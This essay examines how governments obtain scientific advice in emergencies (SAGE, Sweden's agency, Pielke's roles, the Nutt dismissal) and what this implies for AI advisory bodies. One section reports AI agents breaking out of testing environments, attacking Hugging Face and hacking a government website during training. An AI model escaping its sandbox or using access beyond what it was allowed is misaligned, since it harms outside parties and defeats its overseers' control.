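# Scientific Advice to Governments in Crises and Its Lessons for AI

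## How governments get scientific advice in an emergency

Scientific advisers to government tell ministers and officials what the evidence on a question shows, how confident experts are in it, and what would probably follow from each possible course of action. Most of this work is routine. *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reports that more than 70 committees and councils give UK departments scientific and technical advice. In an emergency, advisers must do the same work in days or hours, usually with poor data and before decision-makers understand what they are facing.

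Three emergencies left unusually full records of how governments get scientific advice. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in British cattle in 1986, but ministers did not tell the public until March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. COVID-19 was first noticed in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020.

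### What an adviser does

The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) is the manual for the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee that the UK forms anew for each emergency to give ministers a single source of scientific advice. The guidance defines advice loosely, as some combination of analysis, assessment, evaluation and expert opinion from the natural and social sciences. Advisers are meant to help decision-makers understand the evidence, so that it informs their decisions without dictating them.

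Deciding policy is a separate job from giving advice. A minister who orders an evacuation has to consider the science alongside the law, the cost and what the public will accept, and answers to voters for the result. A regulator has powers that an adviser normally lacks. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with the much looser testing of AI. The main difference between research and advice is that a researcher can choose the question and wait for better data, whereas an adviser is given a question and a deadline and mostly has to answer from what is already known.

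In practice, the roles of advisers, researchers and ministers overlap a little. SAGE can commission new research where none exists. Some advice is also close to binding. The Institute for Government notes that regulations from 2009 require the health secretary in England to carry out the recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation as far as is reasonably practicable. This gives the committee part of the minister's decision, and anyone designing such a committee should give it that power deliberately.

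### Five common forms

The simplest arrangement is one senior scientist with access to the head of government. The UK has had a Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) since 1966, when the prime minister, Harold Wilson, appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. The GCSA is a civil servant who advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads a network of chief scientific advisers in the departments. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the GCSA reports to the cabinet secretary and the prime minister, and no legislation defines the role. The great advantage of a single adviser is speed. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, then GCSA, met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks. But no one person knows virology, reactor physics and software security, and John Beddington, GCSA from 2008 to 2013, described the role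 as "a conduit for advice rather than a ...".

A standing council divides the work of advising among a group that exists whether or not there is a crisis. The US example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which includes outside members appointed by the president. It can have up to 24 members, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Under its founding order, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, it lapses after two years unless the president extends it. Its advice depends heavily on whom the president appoints, and he chooses them before anyone knows what the next emergency will be. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reported that almost all of the first 13 members President Trump named in March 2026 were current or former chief executives of major technology companies.

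An emergency committee, by contrast, gets its members only after a crisis begins. In the UK this committee is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The Government Chief Scientific Adviser chooses its members to suit the event, from lists of experts that the Government Office for Science keeps for different types of crisis. SAGE first met over swine flu in 2009, and later over the volcanic ash of 2010, Fukushima, the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018 and COVID-19. Such a committee is slow to start and depends on its members' goodwill. The UK government acknowledges in its guidance that eminent experts are difficult to assemble quickly, and it promises them little beyond their personal expenses.

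An expert agency can start advising sooner because it already employs the scientists it needs. When an unknown chemical, biological or radiological contaminant threatens the public, the UK Health Security Agency runs a service that coordinates scientific advice before SAGE is convened. But agencies also have their own past advice and programmes to defend, which is one reason to bring in outside experts later.

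National academies are the advisory bodies most independent of ministers. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a self-governing society of scientists that reports on scientific questions when the government asks. Its independence is its main strength, but its committees usually take months to produce a report. In the first days of an emergency, an academy may therefore be more useful as a source of experts than of reports, and the SAGE guidance lists the academies for that purpose.

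Governments combine these forms. Departmental chief scientific advisers usually make up the initial core of SAGE. An existing expert group can turn into SAGE, become a subgroup of it, or stay separate and keep in regular contact. Staying separate suits a group whose independence is worth preserving.

### From a question to a decision

Before 2009, UK ministers heard from specialist groups directly or through the GCSA and the chief medical officer, so advice on BSE did not go through a body like SAGE. The process now starts with COBR, the government's emergency committee of ministers and officials, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister's office decides whether to convene COBR, in consultation with the Cabinet Office and the lead department for the risk. COBR then activates SAGE if the decisions ahead need scientific advice coordinated across government.

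The GCSA can also call a "precautionary SAGE" earlier, when a risk is imminent or growing but has not yet required a COBR. The GCSA or a departmental chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, and in a health emergency the chief medical officer may co-chair, as happened during COVID-19.

Suppose that a new respiratory virus is spreading and a minister in COBR asks scientists whether to close the schools. This may be the wrong question, because closing schools is a policy choice, which scientists have no special standing to make. They can say how much closure would slow the spread, for how long, and with what side effects. They may also know of a measure that would work better, but COBR may never hear of it if it has asked only about schools. SAGE can partly remedy this by writing option papers of its own as well as assessing the options that others propose. A bad question is hard to spot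 afterwards, because every later step can go well and ministers may still not learn what they needed to know.

The SAGE secretariat, a team of civil servants from the Government Office for Science, next has to find experts and divide up the work. During COVID-19, a group of epidemiologists and disease modellers called SPI-M did the modelling. Another group, SPI-B, covered behaviour, and a third, NERVTAG, advised on the virus. On school closures, the modellers would estimate the effect on transmission and the behavioural scientists would consider what families do when schools shut. If the secretariat picks the wrong experts, SAGE can end up with a precise estimate that assumes children stay at home, when in reality they may be with their grandparents. The UK government rightly tells the secretariat to look for the most appropriate experts rather than the most accessible, though the pressure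 of the first week makes it harder to look beyond those who are easy to reach.

Good experts can still start from a wrong assumption. According to the Institute for Government, the UK's 2017 National Risk Register rated the impact of an influenza pandemic as high and that of a new infectious disease as medium. COVID-19 was a new infectious disease. SAGE is supposed to review its subgroups' work and, where time allows, seek outside scrutiny, which catches errors of method but is less likely to catch an assumption that the reviewers share.

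SAGE must then put its discussion into writing. In 2020 SPI-M supplied regular consensus statements on the spread of the virus and the effect of interventions. The secretariat drafts the minutes and turns SAGE's advice into briefs for ministers. The co-chairs clear the papers and minutes, so they ultimately decide what counts as the committee's view. Consensus need not be unanimous, and the government asks SAGE to set out how many of the experts agree, why the others differ, and how uncertain the evidence is.

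Ministers can still misunderstand the advice if it is worded unclearly. "Closing schools would probably reduce transmission" might describe a small effect that the experts are fairly sure of, or a large one that they are much less sure of, and a minister reading a one-page brief cannot tell which. The GCSA helps by usually attending the ministerial COBR to explain the advice, and must be able to present the full range of views, including those from outside their own speciality.

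COBR also takes advice from lawyers, logistics planners and intelligence officials. Economic advice comes separately through HM Treasury, so a SAGE paper on schools would not include the wages that parents lose by staying at home. COBR's policy staff combine the scientific and other advice into options, and ministers decide. The government describes it as good practice not to use any single strand of advice as the sole basis for a decision.

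A government neglects scientific advice when the advice arrives after the decision, or when nobody with power reads it. A government that considers advice to close schools and still keeps them open has not neglected it. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart unless somebody publishes the record. In earlier crises, SAGE's minutes came out only after the emergency was over. The UK government began releasing them during the pandemic, in May 2020, although the Institute for Government found that it did not always meet its target of publishing within a month.

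The remaining danger is that ministers or press officers can distort the advice when they explain their decisions. They may present a political choice as one the scientists made, or repeat a finding without its uncertainty. SAGE's rules give some protection. Its chairs clear the minutes for technical accuracy, and members from outside government may speak freely, except that they should not disclose confidential discussions, appear to speak for SAGE or take public positions on policy. The government can still withhold passages on grounds such as national security or the development of policy, which prevents the public from comparing the advice in those passages with ministers' account of it.

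### The same problem with AI

In 2026 governments needed this kind of help with AI. Over the summer an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out long series of actions without human prompting, broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes other breakouts that AI companies disclosed, often weeks or months late. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training that year.

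Ministers who read such news have familiar questions about what happened, how likely something worse is and what would contain it. But the people best able to answer often work for the companies concerned. Outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access, whereas any suitably equipped laboratory can study a virus once it has a sample.

The UK's main source of advice on AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside government that tests advanced models, in many cases before release, and briefs ministers on the risks. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's official description, *Center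 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists CAISSI's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading evaluations of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

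In October the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, decided to commission a report from PCAST on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. PCAST's members include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops such models. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted one university researcher among the 13 people named to the council.

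An exchange in London at the end of November shows how quickly scientific advice can lead to a government decision. On 28 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. AISI's letter to him is dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told him it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. On 30 November Burnham had the letter published and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

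In this case, an expert agency wrote directly to the head of government. The advice had several strengths. It was quick, it had a clear author, it stated its uncertainty and the public could read it. But a letter from one agency cannot by itself provide the check that SAGE's mixed membership is meant to provide against an assumption shared by everyone in the agency.

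## Where to place advisers in government

A government that wants a check on its own expert agencies must decide where to place the advisers who provide it. That decision consists mostly of five choices: who appoints the adviser, whom the adviser reports to, how secure the post is, what staff and budget it has, and whether the adviser may publish. Countries have made these choices very differently.

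### Five national systems

| Country and adviser | Who appoints | Reports to | Tenure | Staff and budget | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) | Civil service, usually from outside government | Cabinet secretary and prime minister | Stays when the government changes | Government Office for Science, plus advisers in most departments | Speaks to the public directly; government releases SAGE papers |
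| US: White House science adviser | President, with Senate confirmation for the head of the science office | President | At the president's pleasure | Small White House office | Speaks for the administration |
| Sweden: Public Health Agency | Government appoints the director-general | Health ministry | Fixed term | A national agency's own scientists and budget | Issues its own advice to the public |
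| Germany: Robert Koch Institute (public health), Leopoldina (national academy), expert council on COVID-19 | Government for the institute and council; academy elects its own members | Health ministry (institute); chancellor (council); nobody (academy) | Permanent institute and academy; temporary council | Large institute, smaller academy, part-time council | Academy and council issued their own statements; ministry supervises the institute |
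| New Zealand: Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor | Prime minister | Prime minister | Fixed term | Small office | Publishes reports |

The UK's government chief scientific adviser (GCSA) has little formal power and relies mostly on the prime minister's backing. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science Advice in the UK*, former GCSAs stressed that this backing let them seek help from ministers and officials in other departments. Departmental chief scientific advisers answer to managers in their own ministries, and some have much more influence than others. The prime minister's backing also survives a reorganisation better than a ministry's. DSIT, the science department that had housed the Government Office for Science, closed in 2026, and its work went to three other departments.

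A US president can choose a science adviser who shares his aims, which makes him more likely to listen, but he can also leave the job empty. President Trump took office in January 2017, and his first director of the White House science office didn't start until January 2019. New Zealand's adviser role has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because almost everything depends on one appointment. During COVID-19, the country's health ministry, which had the staff to produce daily advice on the epidemic, was the main source of it.

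Germany spread advisory work across bodies with different degrees of independence from ministers. The Robert Koch Institute tracked the epidemic under the health ministry's supervision, while the Leopoldina published statements without needing ministers' approval. The new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, set up the expert council only in December 2021. Having several sources makes it easier for a government to notice when one is wrong, but also to pick the advice it likes best.

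### Sweden's reliance on one agency

Sweden has small ministries and leaves much of the expert work to agencies with wide autonomy. Sweden's COVID-19 Commission (2022), the official inquiry, found that the Public Health Agency led the fight against the virus until at least November 2020 and that the government had no objection. The commission considered the government too dependent on the agency's assessments, for which the director-general alone was ultimately responsible.

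This mattered most in the first weeks. The agency wanted evidence that a measure worked before recommending it, and the government accepted its judgement largely uncritically. The commission concluded that Sweden should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020, including temporary closures of restaurants and shopping centres in mid-March. By contrast, the government put speed ahead of precision in its economic response.

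The agency had regular access to the government, as its director-general had lunchtime meetings with a senior health ministry official almost every day. But the government had nobody comparable to tell it where other scientists disagreed with the agency. The agency appointed an outside reference group on 17 April 2020, after it had settled its overall approach, and the group met too rarely for the agency to make full use of it.

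The government was also badly placed to check the agency. It had moved its crisis secretariat from the prime minister's office to the justice ministry, where the secretariat could not get information directly from agencies under the health ministry. On 8 October 2020, ministers saw information suggesting that the autumn would be worse than the agency's worst-case scenario, but they did not ask the agency for regular analyses until late November.

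Several ministers pointed to the autonomy of Swedish agencies when they explained their relationship with the Public Health Agency. The commission was unconvinced, because the government has quite far-reaching powers over agencies and voters can hold only the government to account. It recommended that the government no longer rely on the agency as its only source of information for decisions in a pandemic, and that Sweden create a crisis leadership body reporting directly to the government.

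The commission nevertheless judged Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures to be fundamentally correct, so its criticism of the advisory arrangement does not depend on Sweden having chosen the wrong strategy. An agency can recommend the right strategy but mistime it, and a government with no other source of advice may find out too late.

### What comparative studies found

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell led the Comparative Covid Response project (CompCoRe), in which more than 60 researchers studied how 16 countries responded to the pandemic. *Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner et al., 2021), the project's interim report, covers health, the economy and politics together, on the view that a failure in one spreads to the others.

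The two leaders summarised the results in *A Stress Test for Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). "Control" countries such as Taiwan kept significant control over all or most of the three areas. "Consensus" countries such as Germany broadly agreed on what to do, but suffered economically. The United States was the main example of a "chaos" country, where people fought over both the aims and the measures.

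Trust in experts was closely connected to trust in political institutions. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School noted that the United States ranked first for preparedness, resources and expertise but had almost 2,000 times as many cases per million people as Taiwan. They blamed this partly on divisive and distrustful politics. If they are right, moving the science adviser to a different office would have helped only a little.

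The three groups are less useful for judging particular designs. They sort countries by how they fared, so a country's group cannot explain why it fared that way. They also date from the first year of the pandemic. By April 2021 Germany had fallen behind the United States on vaccination, although its deaths per million were still much lower.

A separate project, EScAPE, studied scientific advice itself, with more than a hundred researchers in almost 20 countries. Pielke, who took part in the project, reports in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* that advisory systems performed unevenly and that governments often failed to tell advisers what their job was. Italy brought in experts on public health, social science and ethics, but did not combine their work into coherent advice. Pielke also writes that the United States lacked formal high-level mechanisms and relied on political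 appointees. The claim about formal mechanisms is too strong, because Congress had established the White House science office by law in 1976, although the office's existence did not guarantee that the president would use it.

Pielke recommends that governments employ career civil servants who specialise in connecting experts with decision-makers, much as diplomats make the preparations for a summit. This would improve any of the five systems at little cost. A new chief adviser can learn the science of an unfamiliar emergency from colleagues, but needs someone who already knows how to get a paper to a minister.

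### Why excess deaths cannot rank the systems

One way to compare advisory systems is by their countries' excess deaths, which are the deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Excess deaths are a better measure than reported COVID-19 deaths, which depend on how officials count. In Sweden, the National Board of Health and Welfare counted only deaths for which a doctor had identified COVID-19 as the underlying cause, while the Public Health Agency used a faster method that could include people who had died of something else.

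Even when deaths are counted well, how countries rank depends on the period measured. Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021, but at times in the spring of 2020 its death rates were among the highest. The Public Health Agency was the government's main adviser throughout, so the same advisory model would look like a failure if judged on that spring but might seem worth copying if judged on both years.

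Many other things affect how many people die. In its second interim report, Sweden's COVID-19 Commission (2021) cited research showing that people in high-contact jobs, large workplaces and large families were more likely to be infected. Mobile phone data also showed that Swedes were moving around less even before the agency called on them to work from home. Jasanoff and colleagues found that weak public health infrastructure, economic inequality and distrust of government all hindered the response. With so few countries and so many differences between them, nobody can isolate the effect of who appoints the chief scientist.

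The death toll also depends on what ministers decide. A government may reject good advice or follow bad advice, and people can die in either case. The toll also does not measure the schooling and income that people lose because of a policy.

Records of particular decisions are better evidence. An inquiry can use them to establish when advice arrived and whether ministers heard that other experts disagreed. The Swedish commission did this, so it could criticize the government's dependence on one agency while still welcoming the country's low excess mortality.

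### Closeness and distance

An adviser close to the head of government hears early which decisions are coming and can correct a misunderstanding before it becomes policy. The public can more easily believe an adviser who works at a distance, because ministers have less power to reward or punish that adviser for what they say. It is hard to get the full benefit of both closeness and distance. Daily contact makes an adviser look like part of the government, and sometimes makes the adviser think like it, while an outsider may finish a report after ministers have already made the decision.

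*Governing with Evidence* (Pichler, König and Wagner, 2026) collects studies of advisory bodies from six countries and the EU, and finds that neither maximum autonomy nor close alignment with politics guarantees impact. Some contributors asked whether governments take up the advice they receive, but none reached a definite answer. There is therefore little evidence on which position works better, and people designing advisory bodies have to rely partly on judgement.

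In the United States, independence from the president did not make the best-known adviser on COVID-19 credible to people who had come to see the whole subject as political. Anthony Fauci was a career scientist who had served presidents of both parties, but, as Jasanoff and Hilgartner point out, political polarisation left him unable to persuade loyal supporters of Donald Trump.

A government can get some of the benefits of both access and credibility, because the reporting line mostly determines access, while appointment, tenure and the right to publish mostly determine credibility. An adviser can therefore report to the prime minister, as the GCSA does, and still be a civil servant who keeps the job after an election. This seems a better starting point than the US arrangement, in which the president controls both access and tenure. The Foundation for Science and Technology observes two weaknesses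 in the UK arrangement: it depends heavily on a few personal relationships, and a very small circle is prone to groupthink, in which people agree too early and leave their shared assumptions untested. Publication also has a drawback, since a prime minister who expects to read the advice in the newspapers may stop asking awkward questions.

### Canada and the UK on AI

Canada has placed its new AI advisers close to the prime minister. On 2 October 2026, Mark Carney launched the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence and announced its 13 members. According to *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the council. Ministers and departments remain accountable for decisions.

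Carney will also help to set the agenda. AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reported that he would pay particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. This is a sensible use of the council's closeness to the prime minister, because AI affects banks, hospitals and the armed forces at once, and a council inside a single ministry could run into the same barriers as Sweden's crisis secretariat.

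The risk is that the prime minister leaves safety off the agenda. The council is supposed to advise on AI safety, but also on speeding up adoption, building national champions and creating Canadian AI infrastructure. A prime minister mainly interested in growth could fill a year of meetings with the other three topics and neglect safety without deciding to.

Its membership raises a similar concern. The members know a great deal about AI and government, but the public has reason to wonder how freely some of them will criticise either. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance, can speak with authority about the dangers. Other members include a co-founder of a venture capital firm and Thomas Pitfield, Carney's former principal secretary. BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* notes that two members, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick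 Pichette, sat on the task force that advised on the national AI strategy, which the council must now help to revise. Pichette also runs the government's new digital agency.

ISED, Canada's industry ministry, has had an advisory council on AI since 2019 and a separate group on safe and secure AI, which Bengio chairs. The ministry says the new council will build on their work. Bengio can pass a warning from one body to the other, but a government should not rely on one person to do that. It should write down which body must alert the prime minister to a new danger.

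The UK's Council for Science and Technology (CST) sits further from the prime minister. It reports to him, and the GCSA co-chairs it, but its meeting summaries show members discussing which projects to take on next. It also publishes letters of advice, such as *CST advice on growth and global leadership in photonics* (2026), a letter to the prime minister dated 19 February and published on 9 March.

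In October 2026 the council wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about AI sovereignty, broadly a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. It said Britain could end up buying AI without being able to shape it, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* (19 October). The council recommended investing in skills, data and computing, and asked the government to explore a publicly governed British model while keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems.

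The council also wanted a single person in government to coordinate the policy. Narayan is better placed than most ministers to take this up. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported that he attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. But he cannot give orders to other ministers' departments, and he does not have to act on a public letter.

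In an emergency, members of both councils could interpret a test of a dangerous model, but an agency such as AISI or the company that built the model would have to run it. The councils are more useful as a second opinion on what the agency or company reports. To give one, members need to be able to raise subjects that nobody in government has asked about. Canada could reserve part of each agenda for topics the members choose and let them publish their conclusions, while keeping the prime minister involved.

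## What an adviser should and should not say

An adviser to ministers can report what the evidence shows, set out the options, or recommend one. Scholars have argued for decades about which of these is proper, and in 2009 a British minister dismissed his chief adviser on drugs in a dispute over the same question.

### Pielke's four roles

The American political scientist Roger Pielke proposed the best-known answer in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which describes four roles for experts. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarises the roles, and *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) retells his example of a visitor to a town who wants somewhere to eat. A pure scientist takes no interest in the decision and hands the visitor some research on nutrition. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is, without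 saying where to eat. An issue advocate presses the visitor to choose a particular restaurant. An honest broker finds out what the visitor needs, describes all the relevant restaurants and leaves the choice open.

Pielke thinks each role has its place, depending mainly on whether people agree about the aim and how uncertain the facts are. When a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they need information about its path. When a community is deciding whether to permit abortion, no new measurement will settle the matter. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007) says that science can help to resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values.

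In cases like the tornado, Pielke recommends that experts act as pure scientists or, if the decision-maker has a factual question, as science arbiters. In a University of Colorado (2023) podcast, he gave vaccine approval as an example of arbitration. Where values conflict and the facts are uncertain, he wants experts to choose openly between advocacy and brokering. He regards advocates as essential to democracy, but there are usually plenty of them, so governments need to create institutions to act as brokers. These should usually be committees, because one person seldom sees an issue from every side. A broker adds little when rival advocates already cover the whole range of options.

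His main warning is about the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Listeners can allow for an advocate's views only when the advocacy is open, as it was with Independent SAGE, the self-appointed group of scientists that criticised UK policy during COVID-19.

Most emergencies raise both kinds of question. In a pandemic, nearly everyone wants to reduce deaths, but people disagree about how many months of schooling to give up to do so. An adviser may therefore start a meeting as an arbiter and finish it as a broker, and should tell ministers when that role changes.

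Sheila Jasanoff reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist (2008) and objected that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. Her example was the Warnock report of 1984, which proposed that British researchers could experiment on human embryos only up to the 14th day, a limit that people with opposing values could accept. This is a fair objection to treating the honest broker as the ideal for all advisers. But ministers had asked the Warnock committee for recommendations and given it two years. An emergency committee may not be asked for recommendations or have time to develop them.

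Other critics doubt that anyone is as neutral as an honest broker is supposed to be. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, argues instead for the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of "thoughtful partisanship". A thoughtful partisan admits to serving some interests more than others, but still tries to help solve the common problem. This may be the most honest role for an expert who works for a company with a stake in the decision.

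### Who draws the line between science and politics

Pielke's roles depend on telling scientific questions from political ones. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) showed that scientists draw this line partly to suit themselves. He called the effort to draw and defend it "boundary work". It helps scientists win authority and jobs, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed science's usefulness when comparing it with religion and its pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with engineering.

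Advisers and officials do boundary work too. Jasanoff studied scientific advice to US regulators for her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. One of its main findings, which she explains in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that advisers and officials settle the boundary between science and policy together as they give and receive advice, rather than beforehand.

Roussos describes one of Jasanoff's cases, in which the Environmental Protection Agency asked scientists to assess the safety of a pesticide. The scientists knew how the agency would use their answer, so they also began to consider which alternatives would remain after a ban and what precedent it would set. Jasanoff concluded that advisory committees mix scientific and political work, often without the cross-examination and detailed explanations that people expect of other official decisions.

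Advisers can also avoid a hard question by calling it political. In late February 2020, a SAGE paper described it as a political decision whether to start with strict measures and relax them, or to start with a few and add more. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out in *Science and policy in extremis* (2021) that the answer also depended on epidemiology, which made it a "mixed judgement" of values and scientific facts. SAGE would have helped ministers more by splitting the question, so that scientists could estimate how each sequence would affect infections and ministers could decide how much liberty to give up for the difference in infections.

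### How much evidence is enough

Even a factual answer can involve a judgement about values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

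A scientist who has to tell a city whether its reservoir is contaminated can make two errors. A false alarm would do harm C, and missing real contamination would do harm M. If the probability of contamination is p, the expected harm of calling the water safe is pM, and the expected harm of calling it contaminated is (1 − p)C. Raising the alarm therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than C/(C + M). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A scientist who finds a 30% chance of contamination and tells the mayor that the water is safe has in effect treated a miss as less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

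If the 30% is reliable, the scientist should report it and let the mayor choose the threshold. But scientists make similar choices before they have a number. The philosopher Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 using studies of dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who counts doubtful cases as cancer will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and the choice affects every later calculation.

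As Roussos explains, Douglas lets values influence how much evidence is enough, but never take the place of evidence. Defenders of value-free advice reply that voters elect ministers, not scientists, so scientists' values should stay out of policy. The concern is reasonable, but an adviser cannot avoid setting a threshold for how much evidence is enough. The best available answer is to disclose that threshold. The adviser can say which error the committee tried harder to avoid, and whether its conclusion would change if ministers were more worried about the other.

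### The dismissal of David Nutt

Ministers also decide where science ends and politics begins, and they can dismiss advisers who disagree. In 2009 David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which UK ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal classification. The government had recently rejected two of the council's recommendations by moving cannabis from class C to class B, which carries heavier penalties, and keeping ecstasy in class A. In a lecture at King's College London that July, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, shortly after the lecture was published.

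Johnson argued that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. He said ministers had considered and rejected the council's advice, as they were entitled to do, and a chief adviser who attacked their decision would confuse the public about the policy. Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, had already rebuked Nutt for an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. Nutt replied that he had spoken as an academic about scientific evidence, and that an adviser who must keep quiet when ministers disregard the evidence is not independent. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

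Nutt and Johnson were each partly right. Nutt's ranking of harms was scientific work, although it required value judgments, such as how much a drug's damage to families should count relative to its damage to the user's body. His criticism of the cannabis decision went beyond the science. Classification sets prison terms and expresses disapproval, so a minister could accept the entire ranking and still put cannabis in class B. On that point Nutt was openly an issue advocate. But Johnson punished him for the lecture as a whole, which gave other advisers a reason to keep awkward findings to themselves.

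SAGE's rule against taking public positions on policy would treat the two parts of the lecture differently. Under general principles the government published in March 2010, advisers may communicate their advice publicly and should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. If Nutt and the Home Office had agreed on such a rule when he became chair, they might still have fallen out, but over a narrower question.

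### When an adviser may recommend a policy

Birch calls advice "normatively light" if it endorses no course of action, and "normatively heavy" if it endorses one and at least implicitly rejects the others. An adviser giving light advice tells ministers what would probably follow from each option, or which measures would serve a given aim. Light advice still involves values, because somebody chooses which options to mention. Some wording falls between the two categories. If a committee writes that "the science supports" closing schools, it has not explicitly told ministers to close them, but most ministers would read it as a recommendation.

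Birch thinks advisers should normally keep to light advice, because heavy advice creates an "accountability gap". Scientists who recommend closing schools have judged that protecting hospitals matters more than children's education, and voters cannot remove them for it. The minister can say only that he followed the science, so nobody properly answers for the choice.

He makes an exception when a significant fraction of the population is in immediate danger and the government has no adequate plan. Here he draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that political leaders may override ordinary moral rules in a "supreme emergency". On Birch's account, advisers may tell ministers plainly what to do if three conditions hold:

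- The advisers are justified in believing that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
- A neutral presentation of the options would not reliably lead ministers to take that action.
- The outcome would be so catastrophic that averting it outweighs the advisers' usual duty to protect democratic accountability.

Birch applies this to September 2020, when COVID-19 cases in the UK were rising again. SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of bars and restaurants, and said they would need to adopt a package of measures. Ministers adopted one of the five, advice to work from home, and added milder measures of their own. Cases kept rising, and a national lockdown followed at the end of October. Birch argues that SAGE could properly have recommended all five measures, which would have forced ministers to either adopt them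 or be seen ignoring their scientists.

The example shows how easily ministers can pick the mildest option from a list. It is much weaker evidence that a firm recommendation would have worked, because ministers who did not choose a short lockdown from the list might also have rejected a recommendation for one.

The conditions themselves also have problems. Advisers must judge for themselves whether their belief is justified, and confident advisers can be wrong. Birch, for example, criticises SAGE for endorsing a strategy in early March 2020 that it abandoned within two weeks. The second condition requires scientists to predict how ministers will react and to word their advice accordingly. This takes political skill, and ministers who notice scientists doing it may trust them less.

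Advisers who had closer contact with ministers would often not need to replace a list of options with an instruction. Lawrence Freedman, who served on the UK's Iraq Inquiry, argues in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19* (2020) that ministers should question advisers early and actively. He points to the military, where the Chief of Joint Operations must give "policy aware" advice, which in principle starts from the government's objectives and explains the risks of the alternatives. A minister who has questioned the advice is less likely to misread a list of options.

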